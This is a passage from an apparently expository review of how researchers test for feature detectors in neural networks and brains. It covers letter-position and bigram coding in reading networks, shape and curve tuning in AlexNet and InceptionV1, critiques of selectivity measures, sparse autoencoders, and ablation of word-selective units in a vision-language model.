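The overall trend is clear, although the share of units tied to an image position rises between V2 and V4 before it falls. The remainder, which is large in the middle layers, includes units with mixed patterns that respond at a range of positions fitting neither scheme.

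Ordinal coding again rises most at the averaging step, from 37.3% to 83.1%. Averaging over the image erases the position of any pattern, so nearly all image-position coding must disappear there, whatever the network has learned. But averaging cannot create information about a letter's place in the word, so that information must already exist in the IT channels. Explaining how it gets there is the difficult part.

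The test cannot identify detectors for letter pairs, a limitation that matters for the LCD model. Each string contains only one letter that the unit prefers, so a detector for the bigram OR would never receive its preferred stimulus and might be mistaken for a weak O unit or a weak R unit. The 83.1% of units classified as ordinal may therefore include some that respond to letter pairs.

### Space bigrams

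Some V2 units respond to a letter only when it is the first or last in the string, even though each unit receives input from only a small part of the image. Agrawal and Dehaene suggest that such a unit responds to the combination of a letter shape and the blank next to it. They call it a space bigram because it detects a pair of characters, one of which is a space. A network could plausibly learn such pairs, since the space is the most frequent character in French and English text, at about 20%.

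The paper tested the idea with strings such as "x o x", in which every letter has blanks beside it. A unit that codes a space bigram, with a blank before its letter, should also respond to that letter in the middle of these strings, whereas a unit with a true ordinal code should still respond only at its usual place. One V2 unit had responded to J at the third image position, but only at the beginning of a string. With spaced strings, it responded to J there whenever a blank came before it, even in the middle of the string. V4 units behaved similarly, but IT units that preferred the first place kept their preference. The paper illustrates this change with example units and does not give shares by layer, although it does for the 5-by-4 test.

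The proposed circuit works as follows:

1. Some V1 units respond to fine detail and others to coarse patterns of light and dark.
2. V2 units that receive mainly fine detail respond to particular letter shapes at particular image positions. V2 units that receive mainly coarse patterns respond to the edge of a word and are less particular about the letter there.
3. In V4, both kinds of response cover a wider stretch of the image. Letter units respond to one or a few letters over several positions, and space bigrams respond to a broader set of letters next to a blank.
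4. An IT unit adds and subtracts these signals. Suppose one input responds to G, O or C after a blank, and an input with a negative weight responds to O or C after a blank. What remains is a response to G after a blank, that is, to G as the first letter.
5. Units for middle places depend on subtraction too. A response to G anywhere, minus the responses to G beside a blank, leaves G in the middle of the word.
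6. avgIT averages over the image, so the response no longer depends on where the word lies.

Step 4 does not by itself explain why IT units pass the spaced-string test, since every letter in a spaced string follows a blank, not just the first. IT units probably pass because they combine inputs from a wider area. The blank before the first letter is long, while the gap before the middle letter is only one character wide and has another letter beyond it. Agrawal and Dehaene refer to spaces "at some distance" but do not work through this case.

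The account fits some facts about human reading. Since the circuit processes all letters in parallel, longer words should not take longer to read, and for skilled readers in normal conditions they do not. Word length affects reading time when the letters are very far apart or the word is strongly rotated, conditions in which such detectors would fail.

### How good is the wiring evidence?

Claim (c), that units compute their responses from detectors of smaller parts, requires evidence about weights. Agrawal and Dehaene provide more of this evidence than the studies in the previous section. Each IT unit receives input from 256 V4 channels, through nine weights per channel. To estimate how much a channel excites or inhibits the IT unit, they added up its nine weights and multiplied the sum by the strongest response of the channel's word-selective units to 20 strings containing the IT unit's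 preferred letter. They then looked at what the top channels respond to.

One IT unit prefers G at the beginning of a word. One of its two main excitatory channels contained units that respond to G at any position, and the other contained units that respond to round letters, including G and O, to the right of a space. The inhibitory channels contained similar units that prefer other letters. The inputs to two other IT units, one for last letters and one for middle letters, also fit this scheme, as did the inputs from V2 to V4 units.

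This is what the circuit predicts, but the method is coarse. Adding the nine weights discards their arrangement, which matters in a study of position. A channel that excites the IT unit from the left and inhibits it equally from the right has a sum of zero and drops out of the ranking, even though it would be ideal for distinguishing left from right. The method also takes each channel's strongest response over 20 strings, which may come from a string that hardly excites the IT unit. The published diagrams cover only a handful of units and their strongest inputs, which may account for a small part of the total input.

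The main paper does not report any attempt to silence the space bigrams. If the proposed circuit is correct, silencing them in V4 should abolish IT units' preference for the first position while leaving their preference for G largely intact. It would also be useful to examine the network trained only on photographs, because any image classifier is likely to have units that respond where a texture meets an empty background, and these might resemble crude space bigrams before the network has learned any words.

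Agrawal and Dehaene selected units that responded strongly to a word such as PAIN, then had a computer generate the images that most excited them. For IT units, the images contained word fragments that partly matched the word. These units could be fragment detectors, but a unit that simply adds a contribution from P in first place to one from A in second place would also respond most to PA. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the response to PA exceeds the sum of the separate contributions.

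### Bigram units in networks that imitated baboons

An earlier analysis reached the opposite conclusion about bigrams. In a 2012 experiment, six baboons learned to tell four-letter English words from non-words for a food reward, and they classified new words better than chance. Hannagan, Ziegler and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons*, trained a small convolutional network for each baboon on the same strings in the same order. On average, the networks ended up classifying 80.9% of strings correctly, compared with 73.6% for the baboons.

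The analysis covered the 100 units in each network with the strongest connections to the output. A unit counted as selective for a letter, bigram or trigram at a given place if it was active for many words that contained the item and few that did not. Selectivity was measured by d′, the difference between the unit's activation rates for these two groups of words after converting each rate to a standard score, with a threshold of 2. Each network had 6 to 15 letter-selective units, 19 to 63 bigram-selective units and 6 to 43 trigram-selective units. The network for Dan, the baboon who learned the most words, had the most bigram and trigram units. Its counts add up to 118, although only 100 units were examined, because some units met the criterion for several items.

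These counts support the LCD model less than they seem to, because the criterion is lenient and the comparison favours bigrams over letters. A unit that is active for half of the words with a certain bigram and for 2% of the others has a d′ of about 2.05 and passes. Four-letter strings allow 104 combinations of letter and place but up to 2,028 combinations of adjacent bigram and place, so each unit has many more chances to match a bigram. Most of these bigrams occur in very few of the 81 to 308 words that a baboon learned, so a unit that responds to two words for any reason can seem selective for a bigram they share. The same analysis on shuffled words would have shown how many such units to expect by chance.

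Knowing bigrams also helped with the task itself, because the experimenters had balanced how often each letter occurred at each place in words and non-words but had made the two classes differ in their bigrams. Agrawal and Dehaene's network had to name individual words, and knowing which letter is in each place is enough for that. Quite possibly, both reports are correct and each network learned what its task required.

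Hannagan and colleagues had a different explanation for why bigram units appeared in their networks but not in some earlier ones. In the earlier networks, every unit received input from the whole previous layer. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch, which encourages it to specialise in a fragment that later units can combine with others. They concluded that letter-combination detectors require both local connections and several layers. CORnet-Z has both, but Agrawal and Dehaene describe its code as one of letters and their positions. So even if the two conditions are necessary for letter-combination detectors, they do not seem to be sufficient.

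The strings always appeared at the same size and position, so a letter's place in the word always matched its position in the image. Results from the baboon networks therefore cannot show whether their detectors had an ordinal code.

### A model without letters

Linke, Bröker and colleagues (2017), in *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?*, argued that the baboons may not need letter detectors. Pigeons had learned 26 to 58 words in a similar experiment, although their brains lack the pathway that the convolutional networks imitate. Linke and colleagues therefore built a model with no intermediate layers. It connects 14,476 simple features, which record the orientation and contrast of edges in the strings, directly to two outputs, "word" and "non-word". After each trial, the weights of the features that were present change in proportion to the prediction error.

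The model classified new strings better than chance. Like the baboons, it made more mistakes on non-words that resembled words, and more on words with two letters swapped than on words with letters replaced. It also followed the changes in each animal's accuracy, but Linke and colleagues had updated it on every trial with the animal's actual choice as well as the correct answer. They did this to make the model more like a baboon, because it otherwise learned the task almost perfectly after very little training. The model was not given the animals' choices in the test with swapped letters, so that test is better evidence.

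Linke and colleagues tested whether the identity of the word, or of its bigrams or trigrams, helped to predict each baboon's choices. Word identity did for all six baboons, and the first bigram did for five. The same analysis found the same pattern in their model's choices, although the model has none of the word or bigram representations that this pattern is usually taken to show. A string's letters are part of the stimulus, so they can affect the behaviour of a system that has no detector for them.

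This undermines the inference from the baboons' behaviour to detectors in their brains. It does not affect the count of bigram-selective units in the 2014 networks, which came from recording the units themselves. The edge model, which resembles the one-stage detector for the letter T but is larger, shows that the baboon task can be solved without a hierarchy. Reading printed words in any position and size is harder. The model's features are tied to particular places in the string's image, so a shifted word would activate different features, and what the model had learned about the word in its original position would not carry over. Linke and colleagues accept that a hierarchy may be necessary where low-level features are not enough.

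### A strict test that no unit passed

In *Deep generative learning of location-invariant visual word recognition* (2013), Di Bono and Zorzi trained a network only to reconstruct its input, without word labels. The input consisted of ready-made letters in seven slots. The vocabulary was all 120 three-letter strings that can be made from A to F without repeating a letter, and each string appeared at five locations.

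The network had three hidden layers of 30, 60 and 120 units. A simple classifier could read the word from the third layer with 99.4% accuracy, regardless of the word's location. It made many errors when reading from the lower layers, mostly confusing words with the same letters in a different order. No unit in the first layer responded more strongly the closer a string was to its preferred word, but 95% of units in the second layer and 97.5% in the third did. About 31% of these units in the third layer responded equally at all five locations, and none in the lower layers did.

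Di Bono and Zorzi then looked for bigram detectors. To qualify, a unit had to respond at least 10% more to its preferred bigram than to either letter alone. It also had to be maximally active for every word containing that bigram, and to respond less when the two letters changed places. No unit met even the first two conditions.

The results differ from those for the baboon networks partly because the criteria differ. A unit that responds to half of the words containing a bigram could pass the 2014 criterion but not this one. The artificial vocabulary was also a poor test of the LCD model, because the model predicts detectors for frequent letter pairs and every pair in the vocabulary was equally common. Di Bono and Zorzi acknowledge that real words might produce a different result.

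Their network does resemble CORnet-Z in how it responds to the edges of words. In the third layer, the first and last letters together produced a pattern slightly closer to that of the whole word than two neighbouring letters did. Neither network had a built-in special role for outer letters.

Di Bono and Zorzi also describe a network with one hidden layer that Dandurand and colleagues trained in 2010 to recognise words from letters in slots. Strings with swapped letters produced activity close to that of the original word, which suggested that the network had learned letter pairs (bigrams). Hannagan and others later examined its hidden units and found that they instead coded single letters, almost independently of location, and did not code bigrams.

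### Is it the hierarchy that the LCD model proposed?

Agrawal and Dehaene present their circuit as reconciling the bigram and letter-position theories. It keeps much of the LCD model, in that the stages feed forward, receptive fields grow from stage to stage, and units combine simpler signals from the stage before. Space bigrams are also bigrams in a formal sense.

In the 2024 circuit, however, the piece of a word that a unit responds to hardly grows from layer to layer, whereas the LCD model's detectors respond to larger and larger pieces. A V2 unit may already respond to a letter beside a blank, and an avgIT unit typically responds to one or a few letters at one place. Across the layers, the network shifts from encoding position relative to the image to encoding it relative to the word. No single avgIT unit represents a long fragment, and the network identifies a word from the pattern across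 many units. Subtraction is also central to the circuit, but the usual account of wholes assembled from parts omits it.

The circuit is therefore best described as a different kind of detector hierarchy from the LCD model. The LCD model explains why reading networks respond more strongly to strings with frequent bigrams or quadrigrams, but the new circuit does not, because a space bigram responds to a letter at a word's edge however common the neighbouring letter is.

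The 5-by-4 test strongly supports the circuit's change from image position to ordinal position, but it gives weaker support for claim (b), that the units detect parts a person could name. Agrawal and Dehaene expect a unit for the letter O to respond to a picture of a ball, and they say they have not found units dedicated to single letters. Claim (c) is based on a few wiring diagrams, and no experiment has yet interfered with the supposed inputs.

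### Follow-up studies in brains

*Dissecting the cortical stages of invariant word recognition*, which Agrawal (2025) announced as work from his laboratory, looked for the same change in human readers. The study combined MEG with fMRI in a 7-tesla scanner, which can show finer detail than most scanners. Areas V1 to V4 mainly coded image position, while higher regions, including the VWFA, shifted towards ordinal position. In the MEG data, image position dominated the coding of letters from about 60 to 200 milliseconds, and ordinal position emerged between 220 and 450 milliseconds.

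The order matches the network's, but in the brain the position of the whole word remained a dominant influence throughout, whereas only 3.4% of the word-selective units in avgIT were tied to image position. The averaging step probably makes the network less sensitive to position than the cortex. In the first recordings from trained monkeys, most neurons likewise coded image position and only a few coded ordinal position (Agrawal, Saha and colleagues, 2024, *Finetuning primate visual representations with word recognition*).

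These follow-ups involve the researchers who proposed the code, so they are not independent replications. The question of bigrams also remains open. Agrawal says in a conference talk, *Distilling the neural code of invariant visual word recognition*, that recent studies found no evidence for bigram units, but Banerjee and colleagues interpret the effect of rare bigrams posterior to the VWFA as a sign of a stage for word parts. In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026), including Dehaene, still call it debatable whether the VWFA codes letters and their positions or combinations of letters. They recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in 21 patients and found some in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex that are sensitive to letters. The journal assessed the evidence for the paper's central claims as incomplete. Even if the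 finding holds up, letter-sensitive neurons fit both accounts, because the LCD model also has letter detectors.

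## Graded shapes and supposed object detectors in image networks

Letter strings make good graded stimuli because an experimenter can keep the letters of a word without keeping the word itself. Photographs are not made from a fixed set of parts like the alphabet, but an experimenter can still cut a photograph of a dog into pieces and shuffle them.

### Objects cut into blocks

Block scrambling divides a picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random, leaving the contents of each square unchanged. Using more squares makes these intact pieces smaller.

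Grill-Spector, Kushnir and colleagues (1998), in *A sequence of object-processing stages revealed by fMRI*, used this method nine years before the letter-string experiment. They showed people pictures of faces, animals and man-made objects, either intact or scrambled into blocks. Of the visual areas they mapped, the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, was the most sensitive to scrambling. Its response fell when the pictures had 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks, but many voxels stayed active with only 16. Grill-Spector and colleagues took this as a sign that the region represents fragments of objects.

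Detectors of a single size can produce a gradual decline of this kind. Suppose a region detects only fragments a tenth as wide as the picture, wherever they lie. With 16 blocks, each block is a quarter of the picture wide, and the chance that no cut passes through a given fragment is (1 − 0.1/0.25)² = 0.36. With 64 blocks the chance is (1 − 0.1/0.125)² = 0.04, and with 256 it is zero. The response therefore falls in steps from 1 to 0.36, 0.04 and 0. The position of the drop indicates roughly how large the fragments are, but the number of stages cannot be inferred from the number of steps.

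Shuffling also adds straight borders between blocks that do not belong together. A later brain-imaging study, *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, tested eleven people with five grades of shuffling, from intact pictures to 256 squares, and eleven others with diffeomorphic scrambling, which distorts a picture smoothly instead of cutting it up. If a region's response declines in both experiments, the new borders cannot be the only reason.

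In a convolutional network, the effect of scrambling an image's blocks depends largely on receptive field size. An early unit that covers a small part of one block receives an intact piece of the picture. When the block moves, copies of the unit at the new position respond to that piece instead, so the layer's mean activation hardly changes. Only units whose receptive fields span several blocks can be sensitive to how the blocks are arranged. Some increase in sensitivity from early to late layers therefore follows from the architecture and would be weak evidence that the network had learned to detect whole objects.

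Late units may not use the arrangement of an image's parts. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, cite experiments in which image networks appeared to distinguish categories by local rather than global features. Scrambling should have little effect on such a network until the blocks are smaller than the features it relies on. Its late layers could be highly selective for dogs without containing a dog-shape detector.

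### Simple shapes from a monkey experiment

Scrambling changes every part of a picture at once, so it cannot show which part matters to a particular unit. Researchers who record from V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system, use simple outlines instead. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave the same outlines to AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The set has 362 images of 51 closed shapes, most of them at several rotations. Researchers had shown these images to 109 V4 neurons in an earlier study. AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but only 22,096 are distinct, and the rest are copies at other image positions.

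Pospisil and colleagues tested whether each unit responds to one feature of the outline, namely a certain curvature at a certain angle from the shape's centre. Their curvature model predicts the response to a shape as

R = k · max over j of [exp(−(c_j − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_j − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)]

where c_j is the curvature of the *j*th piece of the outline, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and a_j is the angle at which that piece lies. The unit prefers curvature μ_c at angle μ_a, σ_c and σ_a express how much deviation it tolerates, and k scales the result. Only the best-fitting piece of the outline counts.

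One unit in AlexNet's second layer prefers sharp points (μ_c = 1) at the upper left (μ_a = 135°), with tolerances of 0.39 for curvature and 23° for position. A shape with exactly that point should produce the maximum response, k. A blunter bulge in the same place, with a curvature of 0.5, should produce 0.44k, and a sharp point 45° away should produce 0.15k, unless another part of the shape fits better. These five numbers predict 362 graded responses, which correlated at 0.78 with the unit's actual responses.

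The median correlation for the V4 neurons was 0.48. Every AlexNet layer from the second onwards had a somewhat higher median, so at least half of the units analysed in those layers fitted the model as well as a typical V4 neuron did. That is a modest standard, since a correlation of 0.48 means the model accounts for only about 23% of the variation. Recordings from neurons are also noisy, and after Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise, V4 had a higher median than any layer. They excluded units that responded too sparsely, and 13% of all units did not respond to any of the shapes.

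As a control, the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes. This left 99% of the correlations below 0.07, so the model does not fit arbitrary responses well. A second control used an untrained network with random weights. About 14% of its units still had correlations above 0.5, so a moderate fit can arise without learning, but none reached the upper range of the trained network. The fit also improved only slightly with depth, so testing curvature alone would show only a shallow gradient across layers.

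### The same preference in another place

Position produced a much steeper gradient. If a unit detects a pointed corner of an object, it should still respond most strongly to the same shapes when they move a little. Pospisil and colleagues measured this with a score, similar to a correlation, that is 1 if the unit's responses to the shapes follow the same pattern at every position and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

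When the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit for points at the upper left still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its pattern of responses across the shapes was almost unrelated to the pattern at the centre. The photographs that excited it most contained lines at a particular orientation. It had passed the curvature test because shapes with a point at the upper left also have long edges leading to that point.

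Typical scores rose from layer to layer, and only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had medians near or above that of the 39 V4 neurons tested this way. Convolution alone does not guarantee this result, because it ensures only that when a shape moves, a copy of the unit at the new position responds to it. For a single unit to keep its preferences as the shape moves, its weights must combine copies of units in earlier layers in a suitable way. In the untrained network with the same architecture, units in the last three layers very rarely reached the medians of their trained counterparts.

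These results support claim (a), that later layers are more selective, for a property that does not come from the architecture alone. They are less decisive about claim (b), that units detect nameable parts. The best units in the middle layers often responded to parts of object outlines in photographs. One preferred the undersides of light objects, especially dog paws, and another upward points such as wolf ears and steeples. In the two layers before the output, however, the best photograph excited the best-fitting units about four to five times as strongly as the best simple shape. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that shape is one of several properties, along with texture and colour, that drive these late units. The curvature model may therefore describe such a unit's responses to the 362 shapes well and still miss most of what the unit detects.

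The journal's reviewers had mixed views. Their sceptical view was that the result was inevitable, because brains and networks both adapt to natural images and convolutional networks are invariant to position by design. Pospisil and colleagues convincingly answered the point about position with the untrained network. On adaptation to natural images, they replied that the monkeys had grown up in a colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's categories, and that AlexNet lacks much of the brain's machinery, including feedback. They added that if network and brain had differed, critics could have called that unsurprising too. This is fair, but it also means that the resemblance is weak evidence for one theory of vision over another. Pospisil and colleagues conceded that only a minority of units met all of their criteria together.

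### Curves at every angle

Interpretability researchers have run similar tests in InceptionV1, the photograph classifier that Olah and colleagues examined. They borrowed the tuning curve from neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains that a tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as one parameter of the stimulus changes. The parameter orders the stimuli, so nobody has to judge which is closer to the target.

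Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, applied the method to ten curve units in one layer, using artificial curves of different orientations and radii. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover all orientations. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on the responses. The units are active at only about 10% of image positions.

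The radius matters as well as the orientation, because a curve with a very large radius is nearly a straight line. A unit that only detects edges at a certain angle would respond just as strongly to the line as to a curve. A series that varied only orientation could not distinguish such a unit from a curve detector.

Similar mistakes are easy to make with other units. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They often respond at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, so a test with photographs of objects could make them look like detectors of object boundaries. But they also respond where the amount of detail changes within a single surface.

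The weights show which earlier units produce the responses that a tuning curve measures. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a circle unit that takes its input from earlier curve units and a more primitive circle detector. It also lets readers inspect each unit's 50 strongest connections to the previous layer, which guards against cherry-picking. *Curve Circuits* also used artificial curves to compare hand-built curve units with trained ones, so a graded test checked an explanation derived from the weights. This is much better evidence for claim (c), that units combine detectors of smaller parts, than a graded test alone, though it concerns one family of units in one network.

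### Wholes that appear only at the end

A curve is still a fairly local pattern. Networks may also respond to relations between separate parts, which psychologists have long studied in people under the name of Gestalt grouping. Their standard test starts with two images that differ slightly, such as two diagonal lines that lean in opposite directions. The experimenter then adds the same extra lines to both. When the added lines turn one diagonal into a triangle and the other into an open figure, people pick out the odd image among four much faster. The added lines are identical in both images, so they cannot help anyone who looks at the parts separately, and the gain must come from the arrangement.

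Biscione and Bowers gave such images to 16 networks, almost all trained on ordinary photographs. In each layer, they measured the distance between the activations for the two images, first without the addition and then with it. A positive score means the addition made the images easier to tell apart, as it does for people.

In the first experiment, which used dots, a second or third dot helps people distinguish images because it puts the dots close together, gives the pair an orientation, or puts three dots in a line. Reaction times improve by 0.38 seconds for closeness, 0.22 for orientation and 0.36 for the line. In the output layer, all convolutional networks trained with category labels had positive scores for closeness and lines, and half of them had positive scores for orientation. The sizes of the effects ranked in the same order as in people. Scores were close to zero in the early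 layers and negative in the middle layers. The networks responded to the dots, because adding a dot to only one of two images made the images easier to distinguish in every network.

Line figures gave weaker results. Of the five sets with the largest gains in people, three had positive scores in the output layers of all networks trained with labels, and the other two had positive scores in only three of those networks. Almost every network also scored positively on at least one set where the extra lines slow people down. Across all 17 sets, no network's scores correlated significantly with the human results. Most networks scored about as well after Biscione and Bowers replaced the triangles with unfamiliar figures, so familiar shapes do not explain the successes.

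This profile differs from the steady rise expected from a hierarchy of detectors. If middle layers detect combinations of parts, they should already distinguish a triangle from an open figure better than they distinguish one diagonal from another. In people, grouping is widely thought to precede and help object recognition, but in these networks it appeared mostly at the stage that classifies the object. AlexNet was an exception, with positive scores in its fully connected layers before the output. Vision transformers were inconsistent, and three of the four networks trained without labels tended towards negative scores.

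The measurement limits the conclusion in two ways. A distance computed over a whole layer can hide a few units that respond to triangles, just as a mean can hide a few quadrigram detectors. And when Biscione and Bowers compared activations by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall strength, the positive effects shrank and sometimes reversed. They reasonably prefer the ordinary distance because later layers can use the strength of an activation. But since the result depends on the choice of distance, it supports only a cautious claim about when grouping emerges.

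### When is a selective unit a detector?

In the mid-2010s, several studies reported units in image classifiers that seemed to detect whole objects, such as lamps or buses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that these reports relied on misleading measures of selectivity.

One common measure is precision among the strongest responses. Researchers take the 60 images that excite a unit most and count how many belong to the same category. Above 75%, some had called the unit an object detector. Another measure compares mean activations:

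selectivity = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for images in category A and μ_notA its mean for all others.

Gale and colleagues compared these with measures from signal detection, in which the experimenter chooses a threshold and counts any activation above it as a detection. The hit rate is the share of images in the category that exceed the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Gale and colleagues used the threshold and category that gave the highest informedness.

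A hypothetical butterfly unit shows how far the measures can diverge. The test set has 100,000 images, 100 of which show butterflies. The unit's activation is 20 for 20 of the butterfly images, 10 for another 70, and 0 for the last 10. For the 99,900 other images, its activation is 10 for 1,998 and 0 for the rest. The threshold is 5.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top 20 | 20 / 20 | 1.00 |
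| Selectivity from means | (11 − 0.2) / (11 + 0.2) | 0.96 |
| Hit rate | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 1,998 / 99,900 | 0.02 |
| Informedness | 0.90 − 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Share of "yes" responses that are wrong | 1,998 / 2,088 | 0.96 |

Of the images that exceed the threshold, 96% show something other than a butterfly, even though the first two measures suggest an almost perfect butterfly detector. This happens because butterflies are rare in the set. If the set contained 100 butterflies and 100 other images, the same hit and false-alarm rates would put 90 butterflies and 2 other images above the threshold.

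Gale and colleagues found a similar real case in AlexNet. They recorded responses to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, of which 1,241 showed Monarch butterflies. Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated one unit most, and the unit had a selectivity of 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the Monarch images, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all.

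The selectivity formula was misleading more often than precision was. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 by the formula, while only 14 had a precision that high. The formula gives a perfect score to a unit that responds to a single image from a large category and to nothing else. It can also give one unit high scores for more than one category. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, though its strongest responses were most often to orangutans.

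No hidden unit in AlexNet completely separated one category from all others. The closest, another Monarch unit, responded to 8% of Monarchs more strongly than to any other image. Gale and colleagues found no better separation in the examples they chose from newer networks. They tested units that an earlier study had labelled bus detectors because the image areas that activated them overlapped with buses. In VGG-16, one such unit responded on average about ten times as strongly to buses as to other images, but only 53 of its top 100 images came from the bus categories. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the unit with the greatest overlap with buses had no buses among its top 100 images.

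Images generated to excite a unit as strongly as possible were no more reliable for identifying what it detects. Volunteers judged whether the images in a panel had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers produced panels in which at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object. For those units, the object usually did not match the category of the photograph that excited the unit most.

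Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% for the AlexNet unit with the highest informedness, 0.91. By their own definition, that unit's false-alarm rate can be at most about 9%. The 99% figure is instead the share of "yes" responses that are wrong, as in the last row of the table, and even for that it is slightly too high. If all 1,241 Monarchs and 9% of the roughly 720,000 other images exceed the threshold, about 98% of the "yes" responses are wrong. The point about rare categories still holds, but a reader who takes the figure literally will think that the unit responds to nearly everything.

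### Graded detectors and detectors spread over several units

Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector depends partly on terminology. The substantive dispute is whether researchers should be testing a single unit with a single threshold, and there are good reasons to doubt that they should.

The next layer receives the unit's activation as a number, so it can use more than a yes-or-no signal. Without the Monarch unit's activation, the odds that a given photograph shows a Monarch are about 1 to 580. If the photograph is among the unit's top 60, the odds are 59 to 1. Lower activations give weaker but still useful evidence. Curve units also respond less as a curve turns away from their preferred orientation, but they still count as curve detectors.

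Later layers can also combine units. Suppose the network has three butterfly units like the invented one, and their errors are independent. All three exceed the threshold for 0.9³ = 73% of the butterflies and for 0.02³ of the other images, which is about one image in the whole set. Together they detect most butterflies with very few false positives, even though 96% of the images that exceed each unit's threshold are not butterflies. Real units will share some errors, because an orange flower may activate all three, so combining them will help less.

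Neither argument supports the stronger claim that a particular unit is the network's bus detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. If so, the unit may detect that feature, such as a pattern of orange and black, very well, but a test that counts only categories cannot show this. Their bus test has a related weakness, because each photograph has only one label and a street scene labelled as something else may well contain a bus.

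Some networks do develop units that respond to only one item. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowers, a member of their team, on small networks trained to recall lists of words. One unit responded more strongly to every word containing the letter *j* than to any word without it. Such units appeared when the network had to hold several words at once, but not when it learned them one at a time, perhaps because overlapping patterns would otherwise blend. AlexNet identifies only one image at a time, but it is also much larger than the recall networks, so Gale and colleagues cannot say whether the task or the size explains the difference.

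If a feature is a direction across units, as superposition implies, the search has to cover directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder for this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature in the current image. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that a few features account for each activation pattern. For the layer with the curve units, the autoencoder had eight times as many directions as units to describe.

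When Gorton presented artificial curves of different orientations and radii, some autoencoder features matched known curve units, and others responded at orientations those units did not cover. A direction can therefore pass a graded test that every individual unit fails. The autoencoder also split some units that respond to several things. For example, one unit that prefers boundaries with fur on one side contributed to both a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

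Another unit, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This suggests the third was an artefact, but it also means the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, and it includes no comparison with an untrained network. Such a comparison would be useful because an autoencoder with eight directions per unit has many chances to produce something that looks like a curve detector.

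Gorton first trained the autoencoder on only one of the layer's parallel branches, where curve units are concentrated. A second version, trained on the whole layer, had no feature confined to that branch, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of features spread across layers as well. It proposes automated descriptions of features as a next step towards an overview of the whole network.

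InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and current vision models may divide features among their units differently. Hit and false-alarm rates would be just as informative for these models, since a direction, like a unit, yields one number per image. A proposed bus direction should respond to most new photographs of buses and to few of trams, and do so more reliably than the best single unit.

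## Removing the units that a contrast selects

A unit can respond far more strongly to words than to anything else even if the rest of the network doesn't use that response. The weights leading out of the unit may be close to zero, or later units may cancel its signal. Such a unit could pass any graded test without being a feature detector. Ablation can show whether the response matters, as it did in Hannagan and colleagues' small reading network. Since 2025, researchers have also used it in models with billions of weights.

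### Select, silence, compare

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show the network two sets of stimuli, such as words and other images, and score every unit by how reliably it responds more to one set. This contrast is the localizer.
2. Silence the units with the highest scores, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measure the loss on the target task, such as reading.
3. Silence equally many randomly chosen units and measure the loss again.
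4. Repeat both measurements on tasks that should not need the selected units.

Silencing the same number of random units shows how much harm any damage of that size does, and testing other tasks shows whether the harm is specific. Suppose silencing the selected units lowers the reading score by 30 percentage points and the reasoning score by 2, while silencing random units lowers each score by 3. The selected units then matter for reading in particular. If silencing them lowered both scores by 30 points, they would matter for both tasks, and it would be wrong to call them reading units.

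The score is usually a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean activations for the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. With 240 stimuli per set, a unit that averages 1.0 for words and 0.9 for other images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a t of about 11. A unit that averages 10 and 5, with a standard deviation of 10, has a t of only about 5.5, although its difference is 50 times as large. The score therefore measures how consistent a preference is. It contains no information about the weights that lead from the unit to later layers, which is why the ablation is needed.

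### A reading deficit in a vision-language model

Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues followed this procedure in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*. They wanted to simulate dyslexia, which brain-imaging studies associate with weak activity in the VWFA. Their main model, Qwen2-VL-72B, takes images and text as input and answers in text.

The localizer came from a study of human readers and used images of written words, scrambled words, faces and objects. Honarmand and colleagues scored each unit by comparing its response to words with its response to the other three kinds of image pooled. They then silenced units in order of score until the model's accuracy at telling real words from invented ones fell below 65%, which is one standard deviation below the human average. This required silencing 6.89% of the units, all in the fully connected layers of the part of the model that produces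 language.

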